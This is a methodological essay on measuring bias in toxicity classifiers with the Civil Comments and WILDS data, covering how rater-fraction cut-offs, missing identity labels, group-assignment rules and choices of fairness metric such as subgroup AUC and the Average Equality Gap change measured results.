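*P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 10*

which comes to 83%. About one such mention in six drops out of its group by chance. The treatment of ties matters a good deal here, as the same calculation shows for other numbers of raters.

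| Identity raters | Passes "at least 0.5" | Passes "more than 0.5" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 82% | 48% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% |
| 10 | 83% | 63% |
| 100 | 98% | 97% |

If 60% of raters would say a comment mentions an identity group, but only four rate it, a cutoff of "more than 0.5" misses the mention over half the time, while "at least 0.5" misses it less than one time in five. Chance can also add a label that most raters would not give. If only 30% of raters would tick the group, the comment still passes "at least 0.5" 15% of the time with ten raters and 35% of the time with four.

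### What a higher or lower cut-off changes

The counts that Borkan and colleagues published in 2019 use a single cut-off, which the paper does not state. It was probably about 0.5, because the majority votes in *WILDS* give similar proportions of toxic comments. In the 2019 table, 15.0% of comments that mention men and 13.7% of those that mention women are toxic. The equivalent figures for the *WILDS* test set, calculated from its group sizes, are 15.4% and 13.8%.

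An invented example can show how much the groups depend on the cut-off, which a single set of counts can't. In this example, 10,000 of 100,000 comments mention a certain group. Four raters check each comment, and each rater ticks the group with probability 0.8 if the comment mentions it and 0.05 if it doesn't. Of the comments that mention the group, 28% are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. A classifier wrongly flags 12% of the non-toxic comments that mention the group and 5% of the other non-toxic comments, so the true gap in false positive rates is 7 percentage points.

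| Rule for joining the group | Comments in group | Share that really mention it | Toxic | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rater ticked it | 26,678 | 37.4% | 15.5% | 2.2 points |
| At least 0.5 | 10,990 | 88.5% | 25.7% | 6.0 points |
| More than 0.5 | 8,235 | 99.5% | 27.9% | 6.8 points |
| All four ticked it | 4,097 | over 99.9% | 28.0% | 6.7 points |

With a low cut-off, most of the comments labelled as mentioning a group are about something else. Raters seldom mark a group that a comment doesn't mention, but comments that don't mention the group are nine times as common as those that do, so the mislabelled comments outnumber the real mentions. This pulls the group's measured toxicity rate down towards that of the other comments and shrinks the gap between the two rates by two-thirds.

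A high cut-off produces a group in which nearly every comment mentions the identity, but it excludes most of the comments that do. The excluded comments move into the background, which is why the gap in the last row is slightly smaller than in the row above. The smaller group also makes every estimate less precise.

In the example, all true mentions of a group are equally easy to recognise. In actual comments, some are harder to recognise than others, and a strict cut-off favours comments that name the group outright. A study that requires 80% agreement among raters therefore mainly measures how a classifier treats explicit mentions. If explicit mentions are also more hostile, the toxicity rate will keep rising with the cut-off.

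### When misassigned comments shrink a gap, and when they don't

The shrinkage in the table follows a simple rule. Let *q* be the share of comments in the measured group that really mention it, and *r* the share in the measured background that do. Let *A* be the classifier's error rate on comments that mention the group and *B* its rate on comments that don't. If the raters' sorting mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's mistakes, then

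*measured gap = (q − r) × (A − B)*

For false positive rates, *q* and *r* count only non-toxic comments. With the "at least 0.5" rule in the example, they are 0.858 and 0.002, so a true gap of 7 points appears as 6. As long as the measured group has a larger share of true members than the background does, labeling errors shrink the measured gap but can't reverse it. Many researchers find this reassuring, since a gap that still appears with noisy labels should be real.

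Labelling errors can make a classifier appear to treat two identity groups differently when it treats them the same. Suppose it wrongly flags 12% of harmless comments about each group and 5% of the rest. If 95% of the comments labelled as mentioning the first group really do, that group's measured rate is 11.7%. If only 60% of those labelled as mentioning the second group really do, its measured rate is 9.2%. The group that raters recognise less reliably therefore appears to get better treatment.

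Sorting mistakes can also be correlated with the classifier's mistakes. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 harmless comments about gay people use the word "gay", and the classifier wrongly flags 15% of them. The other 300 refer to same-sex couples in other words, and it wrongly flags 5% of those. The true false positive rate is 12%. If the raters recognise every explicit comment but only half of the indirect ones, the measured rate is 13.2%. The gap from a background rate of 5% then grows from 7 points to 8.2. This pattern is quite plausible for a classifier that reacts to particular words, because those words also make a mention easy for raters to spot.

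Regression is another exception. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call it a widespread misconception that misclassification always weakens an effect. Random errors do weaken it in an ordinary linear regression with one explanatory variable, but with several variables, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can make an effect look larger than it is.

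### Correcting for misclassification

TeBlunthuis and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the 448,000 identity-labelled comments, although the errors they studied were in toxicity and not in group membership. They obtained Perspective's toxicity classifications in November 2022 and treated the crowd's majority view as the truth. Perspective was right 92% of the time. Its mistakes were not random, however: it wrongly called comments toxic more often when they mentioned race or ethnicity, with a correlation of 0.12. (The paper calls these identity mentions "identity disclosure".)

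That modest correlation was enough to change the conclusions of two regressions. The first predicted toxicity from the number of likes and mentions of race or ethnicity. Likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's labels but no detectable effect with the human labels. The second predicted whether a comment mentioned race or ethnicity, and Perspective's errors obscured a direct relationship between likes and those mentions.

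The remedy they propose, maximum likelihood adjustment, needs human labels for only a random sample of comments. The sample shows how often the classifier errs on each kind of comment. For every other comment, the method considers both possible true labels and weights each by its probability. If *x* is the true label, *W* the classifier's label, *Y* the outcome and *Z* the other variables, each such comment contributes

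*P(Y, W | Z) = Σ P(Y | x, Z) × P(W | x, Y, Z) × P(x | Z), summed over x = 0 and x = 1*

The middle term, the error model, includes *Y*, which allows the classifier's error rate to differ between comments that mention race and comments that don't. In the paper's test on Civil Comments, the correction worked with 10,000 human labels. Of the four methods simulated, it was the only one that handled both random and systematic errors whether the misclassified variable was the cause or the outcome. Such corrections are rare. Of the 48 published studies reviewed in the paper, only one had made any.

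In principle the same formula works for group membership, with *x* as a true mention and *W* as the verdict of a few raters. But TeBlunthuis and colleagues assume the human labels are correct, and here those labels are in doubt. A researcher would need better labels for a sample, perhaps from 20 raters per comment or from careful reading. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that modelling human and machine errors together requires more complex methods and stronger assumptions.

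Most researchers could make a rougher correction by reading a random sample of comments from the group and from the background, estimating *q* and *r*, and dividing the measured gap by *q − r*. In the example, dividing 6.0 by 0.855 recovers the true gap of 7 points. The correction fails in the same cases as the rule it inverts, including when the classifier and the raters make mistakes on the same comments.

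### Keeping the fractions as weights

A study can also skip the cut-off and let each comment count towards a group in proportion to its rater fraction. The weighted false positive rate for a group is

*Σ aᵢ × fᵢ / Σ aᵢ, summed over non-toxic comments*

where *fᵢ* is 1 if the classifier flags comment *i* and 0 if it doesn't. A comment at 0.4 contributes four-tenths of a comment. Ties no longer matter, and one rater's change of mind shifts a comment's weight a little instead of moving it in or out of the group. Toxicity fractions can work the same way, with a comment at 0.25 counting as one-quarter toxic and three-quarters non-toxic.

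For identities, though, weighting can do worse than a cut-off. In the invented example, real mentions would carry a total weight of 8,000 and stray ticks 4,500, so over a third of the group's weight would come from comments that don't mention the group. If each comment's remaining weight, *1 − a*, counts towards the background, the measured gap is 3.9 points, compared with 6.0 for the "at least 0.5" cut-off.

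A rater fraction is a poor weight when it differs greatly from the probability that a comment mentions a group. In the example, only 1.6% of comments with one tick out of four actually mention the group, yet each gets a weight of 0.25. The share is 56% with two ticks and 99% with three. These percentages would make much better weights, but estimating them requires a model of how often raters err. Plain fractions suit toxicity better, because the division of opinion is arguably what a toxicity label should measure.

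### Merging identities before or after the cut

Researchers may want to merge small identity groups, and the result depends on whether they merge before or after applying a cut-off. Suppose ten people rate a comment, and four tick "homosexual" and three tick "bisexual", giving fractions of 0.4 and 0.3. If a study applies a cut-off of 0.5 to each identity and then merges them, the comment falls below both cut-offs and is left out of the merged LGBTQ group.

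If the study pools the raters first, the result depends on how many of them ticked both options. If the three who ticked "bisexual" are among the four who ticked "homosexual", four raters out of ten saw an LGBTQ mention, and the comment still fails. If nobody ticked both, seven out of ten saw one, and the comment passes. In general, the pooled fraction lies between the larger of the two fractions and their sum, capped at 1. The competition files contain only totals, so finding the exact pooled fraction requires the individual raters' answers, which Jigsaw released separately. Adding the two fractions is no substitute because it double-counts any rater who ticked both options.

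*WILDS* turns each identity's rater fraction into a yes-or-no label, with a cutoff of one half, before combining identities into broader groups. Its LGBTQ label is 1 if any of five original labels is 1: homosexual, bisexual, other sexual orientation, transgender or other gender. It builds "other religions" in the same way from Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religion. This order probably loses comments about a community as a whole. For "the Pride parade was great", one rater might tick "homosexual", another "transgender" and a third "other sexual orientation", and none of the three options may reach half.

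The Community Data Science Collective hosts a script that prepares data for the 2023 misclassification paper. It also applies the cutoff to each identity column before merging the columns. Its merged variable for sexual orientation omits the column for homosexual, gay or lesbian, which had over eight times as many comments as the heterosexual column in the 2019 table. The omission doesn't affect the paper's two examples, which use race and ethnicity, but anyone who reuses the code for sexual orientation would lose most of the group's comments.

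### What "identity greater than 0" means

Some studies define a group with the condition "identity > 0". Applied to the original fractions, it selects every comment that at least one rater ticked for that identity. In columns already converted to 0s and 1s, it selects only the comments that passed the earlier cut-off. In the invented example, the two readings give groups of 26,678 and 10,990 comments.

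Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, write the condition as "greater than 0". They compare training methods by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over 16 groups that each combine one of eight identities with a toxicity label. They took their data from the WILDS software package, and their identities include the merged LGBTQ and "other religions" groups that *WILDS* created. *WILDS* describes its identity labels as zeros and ones from a majority vote, so "greater than 0" almost certainly means a majority in this paper. Applying the same condition to the Kaggle or TensorFlow files would produce quite different groups.

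Listing the distinct values in a column shows whether it holds binary labels or fractions, because a binarised column has only two. A reader without the data can look at group sizes instead. The *WILDS* test set has 14,295 comments that mention men, so a much larger number on the same split would suggest the "any rater" reading.

### Comments that nobody checked

The most consequential mistake at this stage is treating comments that nobody checked for identity as if they mentioned none. The identity columns are empty for 78% of the corpus, and the Kaggle files mark each empty field as "NaN" ("not a number"). In Python, the comparison "NaN ≥ 0.5" returns false without any warning, and some programs replace missing values with zeros before comparing. Both add the unchecked comments to the background, along with comments that mention no identity.

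Borkan and colleagues count 44,484 comments that mention men in a training file of 1,804,875, or 2.5%. But according to TensorFlow, raters checked only 405,130 comments in that file for identity mentions, so the 2.5% figure treats the other 1.4 million as if none of them mentioned a man. Among the checked comments, the share is 11%. It is 10.7% in the *WILDS* test set, which contains only checked comments.

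Many of the unchecked comments surely mention men. If 3.2% do, the background contains as many comments that mention men as the male group does. The rate is probably lower than the 11% among checked comments, because Jigsaw preselected some of those for identity content, but it would have to be very low for the background to contain few mentions of men.

These hidden mentions only slightly affect a measured gap, since they are a small part of a very large background. The change in the background's make-up can matter more. If a classifier wrongly flags 7% of harmless comments that mention men, 5% of the other checked comments and 3% of the unchecked ones, which may be about blander subjects, the gap among checked comments is 2 points. Adding the unchecked comments lowers the background rate to about 3.4% and widens the gap to about 3.6 points. So this error can exaggerate a gap, unlike the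 random misassignment described above, and the large background makes the exaggerated figure look very precise.

Even careful studies can run into this problem. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* drew "identity-neutral" comments by excluding those with identity labels for the two groups it studied. If comments that were never checked for identity mentions remained eligible, some of the neutral ones probably mentioned those groups. To find comments that did mention them, the researchers combined the labels with models that detect identity mentions in text. Such models could screen the neutral comments too. Missing labels also appear to have affected a 2026 study of calibration.

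Readers can often spot the error from published totals. A study that reports results by identity on 1.8 million training comments, or on all 97,320 comments in a Kaggle test file, has either inferred the missing identities or read them as zero. An unusually large "no identity" group is another clue. In the *WILDS* test set, the eight identity groups add up to 71,854 of 133,782 comments, so at least 46% mention none of the eight. If the full corpus has similar proportions among its checked comments, reading missing labels as zero would raise that share to at least 88%.

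One line of code can remove the comments that have no identity raters. The script hosted by the Community Data Science Collective does this before it applies any cut-off, and TensorFlow's identities version of the dataset already excludes them.

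## Assigning comments to identity groups

After the cut-off, each comment has a yes or a no for every identity, and some comments have several yeses. An invented example is "The panel had a Black man and a white man on it, and both talked sense about the budget." Raters would probably find it harmless and tick Black, White and male. Researchers who want separate results for these groups need a group-assignment rule, which determines the group or groups each comment counts toward.

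| Rule | Groups the comment joins |
|---|---|
| Overlapping groups | Black, White, male |
| First match | whichever of the three comes first in the list |
| Any identity | one group for all comments that mention an identity |
| One chosen identity, here Black | comments that mention Black people |
| Exclusion of multiple mentions within a category | male only, because the comment mentions two races |
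| Overlapping groups plus pairs | Black, White, male, Black and White, Black and male, White and male |

Most studies also split each group by toxicity, so this comment would join the non-toxic half.

### One classifier under different rules

An invented test shows how much the rule matters. It has 19,000 harmless comments, and the classifier struggles only with those that mention both Black and white people:

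- 2,000 mention only Black people, and it wrongly flags 10% of them.
- 4,000 mention only white people, and it wrongly flags 10%.
- 1,000 mention both, and it wrongly flags 40%.
- 12,000 mention neither, and it wrongly flags 5%.

| Rule | Black | White | Highest rate in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping groups | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| First match, Black listed first | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| First match, White listed first | 10% | 16% | 16% |
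| Any identity | not reported | not reported | 14.3% |
| Exclusion of comments that mention both | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Overlapping groups plus pairs | 20% | 16% | 40% |

The same classifier could therefore have a worst error rate of 10% or 40%, depending on the assignment rule. Under first match, the order of the list determines whether the classifier appears to treat comments about Black people or comments about white people worse. Exclusion removes this difference, but it also removes every comment that would have revealed the problem.

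The rule can also change the background, the comments a group is compared with. Suppose the background for the White group is every comment outside it. When groups can overlap, the classifier wrongly flags 5.7% of that background, and the gap between the White rate and the background rate is 10.3 percentage points. If each comment instead goes only to the first group it matches, and Black is listed first, the 1,000 comments that mention both races move from the White group into its background. The background rate rises to 8%, the White rate falls to 10%, and the gap shrinks to 2 points.

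### Overlapping groups in the WILDS version

*WILDS* measures worst-group accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, made by dividing comments about each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Separating them by toxicity matters because a classifier could have the same overall accuracy for two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

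Under this rule, a group's accuracy is how often the classifier is right about comments that mention the group, whatever else they mention, which is probably what most readers want to know. But if comments mention several groups, it doesn't show which mention causes the errors. For one model in the paper, accuracy on non-toxic comments was 72.2% for those that mention Black people and 73.4% for those that mention white people. No other identity was below 76%. People often mention Black and white people together, so the two low scores may partly reflect the same comments counted twice.

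The 16 groups also leave out every comment that mentions none of the eight identities. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) counts 160,917 such comments among the 269,038 in the training set, or 60%. These comments affect a model's average accuracy but cannot determine its worst-group accuracy.

A study can use overlapping groups by including a comment once for each identity it mentions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including Civil Comments with the *WILDS* splits. They list 71,854 test comments, exactly the sum of the *WILDS* group sizes, so they almost certainly counted each comment once per identity and dropped comments that mention no identity. The comment about the panel would appear three times.

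Copying changes the average accuracy but not the accuracy for any of the 16 groups. A classifier that labels every comment non-toxic would be right about 89% of the time on the full *WILDS* data and 82% of the time on the copies, because comments that mention identities are more often toxic. Average accuracies from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable, even if both papers report using the *WILDS* splits.

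The copies also allow a rough estimate of how many comments mention more than one identity. Yang and colleagues list 148,304 training comments, including copies, while Idrissi and colleagues count 108,121 that mention at least one of the eight identities. That is an average of 1.37 identities per comment. If the comments with several identities mention two or three each, they make up between 19% and 37% of those 108,121 comments, so the choice of rule affects a large share of the comments in a fairness test.

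### Identities that WILDS merges or leaves out

The two merged groups, LGBTQ and "other religions", are large enough to give more precise scores, but each score mostly reflects the largest identity groups within the merged group.

Merging gay and transgender mentions into one LGBTQ group can hide a high error rate for transgender mentions. In the 2019 counts, the original training file had about 7,900 non-toxic comments that mention gay people and 2,000 that mention transgender people. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of the comments that mention gay people and 40% of those that mention transgender people. Ignoring any overlap, the error rate for the merged group is 24%. A reader who saw only that figure would see a moderate problem for LGBTQ people in general and could not tell that the rate for transgender mentions is twice the rate for gay mentions.

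This loss matters because the merged identities can differ a lot. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, kept transgender and homosexual mentions separate when they tested a statistical method on Civil Comments. The method estimates how much more common something is in one group than in another when many cases go unrecorded, as may happen when raters miss toxic comments. Comments that mention transgender, Black, Muslim or gay people had the highest estimated rates of toxicity. Nobody could obtain a separate estimate for transgender mentions from the merged *WILDS* groups. (The paper describes this toxicity as "directed towards" such users, but the labels record only whom a comment mentions.)

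"Other religions" is an even more mixed group, and it includes atheists even though atheism is not usually considered a religion. Comments about antisemitism, arguments with atheists and descriptions of a Hindu festival all count towards the same score. A classifier could wrongly flag many harmless comments about Jewish people and still score well on this group if it handled the other comments correctly.

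Eight of the 24 original identities are in none of the groups: heterosexual, Asian, Latino, other race or ethnicity, and all four kinds of disability. In a *WILDS* test, a comment about Latino farm workers counts as mentioning no identity unless it also mentions one that is in a group, such as men. The paper gives two reasons for omitting psychiatric or mental illness, which the Kaggle competition had evaluated. There were too few comments for accurate estimates, and the omission seemed unlikely to affect the worst-group score because accuracy appeared higher for this group than for the others.

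Researchers can recover the separate identities from the Kaggle files or from TensorFlow's identities version. They can also safely test a model trained on the *WILDS* training split on the original test comments, because *WILDS* put all of those comments' articles in its own test split. A model trained on the full Kaggle training file can't be safely tested on the *WILDS* test split, because it would have been trained on most of that data. *WILDS* enlarged its test split with articles from the original training split, which make up two-thirds of the articles in it.

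### First match

Under first match, a program checks a comment against a list of identities in order and assigns it to the first one that matches. A 2026 study of calibration appears to use this method. It is convenient because every comment belongs to exactly one group, so the group sizes add up to the size of the test set and a simple table can show them all.

However, this rule seldom produces groups that anyone would want to study. In the order *WILDS* uses (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White), the comment about the panel counts as male, but in alphabetical order it counts as Black. White comes last in both lists, so the White group would contain only comments that mention white people and none of the other seven identities. Readers who saw this group labeled "White" in a table would take it to cover all comments about white people.

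The first identity in the list keeps all its comments, and later ones tend to lose more. The losses also depend on which identities people mention together. If male comes before female, the female group loses comments about husbands and wives. The remaining comments about women may be easier or harder to classify, so the group's error rate can rise or fall.

Assigning each comment to the identity with the highest rater fraction often leads to the same problem, because fractions can tie. For example, all four raters of the panel comment might tick Black, White and male, giving all three identities a fraction of 1. Many programs break such ties by taking the first column.

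Readers can often detect first-match assignment from a paper's totals. If the sizes of the identity groups and the "no identity" group add up exactly to the number of test comments, each comment has only one group. With overlapping groups, the total should be noticeably larger. Researchers can reverse the list and rerun the analysis, since any result that changes depends on the order.

### Any identity

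Some studies combine all identities into one yes-or-no question: does the comment mention any of them? With the toxicity label, this gives four groups. Idrissi and colleagues use it for training and give these counts for the *WILDS* training split:

| | Mentions any of the eight | Mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 90,337 | 148,186 |
| Toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 |
| Share toxic | 16.4% | 7.9% |

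These groups are large and don't overlap. They suit a study of whether mentioning any identity changes how a classifier treats a comment. Comments that mention none of the eight identities form a clear background group.

The rule can't show which identity is affected. Male, female and Christian mentions make up 61% of identity mentions in the *WILDS* test set, so a combined score mainly describes comments about men, women and Christians. The model with 72.2% accuracy on non-toxic comments about Black people averages about 86% across all eight identities, weighted by group size. Although that average counts some comments more than once, it still shows that a combined score can look acceptable while the model does much worse on one group.

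"Any identity" also has two meanings. Idrissi and colleagues describe it as any of the eight *WILDS* identities, but the "identity_any" column in the *WILDS* data combines all the original identities, including mental illness. The comment about Latino farm workers belongs to the background under the first definition and to the identity group under the second.

### Excluding comments that mention several identities

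Some analyses need each comment to belong to only one group within a category such as race or gender. One solution is to remove comments that mention several identities in the same category. The panel comment would then drop out of the analysis of race but stay in the analysis of gender.

This rule gives the cleanest comparison between groups such as comments about Black people and comments about white people, because no comment is in both. However, the comparison only shows how the classifier treats comments that mention a single race. The excluded comments are probably not typical. They include comparisons between Black and white people, which are common in arguments about race, and comments about marriages or sexism that mention both men and women.

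Comments with several identities also seem to be toxic more often. In the *WILDS* test set, 17.9% of group entries are toxic when a comment counts once for each identity it mentions. Among training comments that mention any identity, 16.4% are toxic when each comment counts once. These figures come from different splits, but *WILDS* assigned articles to the splits at random, so the difference probably means that toxic comments mention slightly more identities. Excluding comments with several identities would then make the groups a little less toxic than the discussions they are meant to represent.

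A stricter version removes every comment that mentions more than one identity of any kind. By the estimate above, it would discard between 19% and 37% of the comments that mention one of the eight identities. A study should report how many comments it excluded from each group, whichever version it uses.

Working by category also changes the background, meaning the comments that a group's comments are compared with. Shanmugam and Pierson use comments that don't refer to the group's category at all. For Muslims, the background is comments that don't mention religion, including the panel comment and many others about race or gender. For Black people, it is comments that don't mention race, including many about Muslims.

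Such a background can make a group's toxicity look less unusual. In the *WILDS* test set, 23% of comments that mention Muslims are toxic, almost three times the 7.9% rate for training comments that mention none of the eight identities. But by a rough calculation from the group sizes, about 11% of comments that mention no religion are toxic, and 23% is only a little over twice that. Ratios for a religious group and a racial group also have different baselines, so a larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of toxicity.

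### Training on some groups and testing on others

Researchers may define groups differently for training and testing, usually because several training methods require each comment to belong to exactly one group. One such method is Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. In testing, a comment can belong to several groups because researchers can compute accuracy separately for each one.

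Papers that all report worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments have used quite different training groups for Group DRO or close variants of it:

- *WILDS* includes a version with two groups, toxic and non-toxic.
- It also includes a version with four groups, which combine toxicity with whether a comment mentions Black people. Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, use the same four.
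- Idrissi and colleagues use the four groups based on any identity.
- *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), which introduces a training method that doesn't need group labels, says that it trained Group DRO on the 16 *WILDS* groups.
- *WILDS* also includes a version with 512 groups, one for every possible combination of the toxicity label and the eight identities.

The last option gives each comment one group without losing information about its identities, but most groups are tiny. The two groups for comments that mention no identity contain 60% of the training comments. The other 510 average about 212 comments each, and many must be almost empty because some combinations are common. The panel comment would share its group only with non-toxic comments that mention Black people, white people and men, but none of the other five identities. In the paper, this version performed about as well as the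 other Group DRO models.

Kim and colleagues trained on the four groups based on Black mentions because they thought training on every combination would be inefficient, then tested on all 16 groups. During training, the panel comment counts only as a non-toxic comment that mentions Black people. In the test, it also counts toward the White and male groups. A comment about two white men is in the same training group as one that mentions no identity, because neither mentions Black people.

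*WILDS* had picked Black mentions because non-toxic comments about Black people had the lowest accuracy of any non-toxic group. Training on the four groups slightly improved accuracy on comments that mention Black people but reduced it for some other groups, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. For a simpler method that samples equally from each training group, worst-group accuracy fell from 69.2% with two groups to 66.2% with four. For Group DRO, it was 69.1% with two and 70.0% with four, a difference within the variation between runs. So the choice of training groups can affect accuracy, but the effect depends on the method, and focusing on one identity can reduce accuracy for another.

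Testing on only the four training groups would have shown the improvement for Black mentions but not the decline for LGBTQ mentions, which appears when testing on all 16 groups. Using more detailed groups in testing than in training can therefore be a strength, as long as the paper reports both.

Groups also matter at a third stage, when researchers choose which version of a model to keep. They usually train many versions with different settings and compare them on a validation set. Idrissi and colleagues point out that every method they tested needed group labels at this stage, including methods that ignored groups during training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over Civil Comments and three other datasets, fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

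A model described as "trained without group labels" may therefore have had its settings chosen with them. Readers need to know which groups a paper used for training, choosing the model and testing to interpret its results. In their description of Civil Comments, for example, Idrissi and colleagues specify the four groups they use to train Group DRO, but not the groups they use for testing.

### What happened when a test added pairs of identities

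A classifier can treat comments about each identity well enough and still fail on comments that combine them, like the invented classifier that struggled with comments about both Black and white people. Tests can look for such failures by adding a group for each pair. Eight identities form 28 pairs, and splitting each pair by toxicity gives 56 groups. With the original 16, that makes

*16 + 2 × (8 × 7 / 2) = 72 groups*

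*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports worst-group accuracy on both sets of groups, using the same eight methods and the same test set. Such direct comparisons of two assignment rules are rare.

| Method | 16 groups | 72 groups | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 57.2% | 52.8% | 4.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 58.9% | 51.7% | 7.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 60.2% | 56.5% | 3.7 |
| Class reweighting | 67.7% | 61.9% | 5.8 |
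| Bitrate-constrained DRO, first version | 68.7% | 62.9% | 5.8 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO, second version | 68.9% | 62.5% | 6.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 69.4% | 60.5% | 8.9 |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 63.0% | 7.0 |

*Each figure is an average over five runs.*

Ordinary training minimises average loss regardless of group. Class reweighting gives the toxic and non-toxic classes equal weight in the loss. Learning from Failure, CVaR DRO and Just Train Twice give extra weight to comments that a model classifies poorly, but identify them differently.

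Every method's score fell when the number of groups increased from 16 to 72, by about 6 points on average. No score could have risen, because each is the minimum across groups and the 72 groups include the original 16. Group DRO's score fell by 7 points, more than its lead over any of the four closest methods on the 16 groups. A paper that used the larger set could therefore appear to report a much worse model than a paper that used the smaller one, even if the models were identical.

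The new groups also narrowed some of the differences between methods. Just Train Twice beat ordinary training by 12.2 points on the 16 groups but only 7.7 on the 72. It dropped from second place to fifth, behind class reweighting, and Learning from Failure dropped below ordinary training. These changes in rank are less certain than the overall fall, because the standard errors are between 0.5 and 1.1 points. Just Train Twice and class reweighting are close enough in both tests that chance could have changed their order.

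Some of the fall probably comes from small groups, whose scores vary more by chance. Only 520 toxic comments in the *WILDS* test set mention other religions, so each of the seven groups of toxic comments that mention both this identity and another can't be larger than that. Repeating the training five times doesn't solve this, because all five models are tested on the same few comments. *WILDS* says that models may do badly on combinations of identities, but that the dataset has too few comments mentioning them for reliable estimates. It suggests generating extra test comments from templates.

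The published results of the 72-group test also include only each method's lowest score, not the group that produced it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the methods do worst on the same group, or whether that group is large enough for its score to be reliable. Publishing the size of every group and each method's accuracy on it would answer both questions. Even then, the panel comment would count in six groups, none of them specific to comments that mention Black people, white people and men together.

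There is less direct evidence about the other rules. The invented example shows that first match and exclusion can change a result, but not how much they change results for real classifiers. Researchers could measure this with little computation, since they can apply each rule to the same set of predictions without training another model.

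## Choosing a fairness metric

Once every comment has a toxicity label and a group, researchers have to choose a fairness metric. Some metrics use the classifier's scores directly. Others first use a threshold to decide whether each score is high enough to flag the comment. This threshold is different from the cut-offs in earlier sections, which applied to the fractions of raters. The same classifier can look fair on one metric and unfair on another because each metric measures a different kind of failure.

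### Three AUCs for each identity

AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing. It doesn't depend on a threshold. For every identity, Borkan and colleagues calculate it on three different sets of comments:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and non-toxic comments that both mention the identity. A low value means that the classifier has trouble telling insults from harmless remarks within the group.
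- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with non-toxic comments that mention the identity. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high, which is likely to cause false positives.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic background comments with toxic comments that mention the identity. A low value means that toxic comments about the group score too low, which is likely to cause false negatives.

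Here are a classifier's scores for 13 invented comments.

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 0.10, 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 |

For BPSN AUC, pair each of the three toxic background comments with each of the four non-toxic subgroup comments, which makes 12 pairs. The toxic comment at 0.90 scores above all four harmless ones. The toxic comment at 0.60 scores below the harmless one at 0.70, so that pair is in the wrong order. The toxic comment at 0.40 scores below the harmless ones at 0.55 and 0.70, which makes two more. Three pairs are misordered and nine are correct, so

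*BPSN AUC = 9 / 12 = 0.75*

A tie would count as half a correct pair. The other two AUCs are both 1, because the two toxic subgroup comments score above every harmless comment in the table. But no threshold separates the toxic comments from the harmless ones, because any threshold low enough to flag the toxic background comment at 0.40 also flags two harmless comments about the group. This problem would not show up in a study that reported only Subgroup AUC.

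The share of toxic comments in a group doesn't affect these metrics. If the group had twice as many harmless comments with the same spread of scores, BPSN AUC would still be 0.75. This matters for Civil Comments, where that share differs a lot between identities.

The choice of background affects BPSN and BNSP AUC. Google's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019), which provides code for all three metrics, converts missing identity fields to "false", so its background includes comments that nobody checked for identity. The tutorial's charts label BPSN AUC "negative cross AUC" and BNSP AUC "positive cross AUC".

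### The Average Equality Gap

A classifier can score comments about a group slightly too high without putting any of them above a toxic comment. The AUCs miss this because they only compare toxic comments with non-toxic ones. The Average Equality Gap (AEG) compares like with like:

*AEG = ½ − P(a background comment scores higher than a subgroup comment)*

The negative AEG uses only non-toxic comments, and the positive AEG uses only toxic ones. Zero means neither subgroup nor background comments tend to score higher. A value of 0.5 means every subgroup comment scores above every background comment, and −0.5 means the reverse. In the example above, the non-toxic comments form 16 pairs, and the background comment scores higher in four of them, so the negative AEG is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

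The AEG is named after the equality gap, the difference between the subgroup's and the background's true positive rates at one threshold. Borkan and colleagues also define the AEG as the average of that difference over all thresholds. As printed, this definition has the opposite sign from the formula given here, but their published values match the formula.

They tested the metrics on simulated scores with known faults:

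| Simulated fault in the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and non-toxic mixed together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, without overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
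| More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

In the first row, the AUCs are almost perfect, but a harmless comment about the group scores above a harmless background comment 92% of the time. Whether this does harm depends on how a site uses the scores. A threshold set between the scores of the harmless and toxic comments would cause hardly any errors. But a newspaper that held every comment above a low score for review would delay a far larger share of the harmless comments about this group than of other harmless comments.

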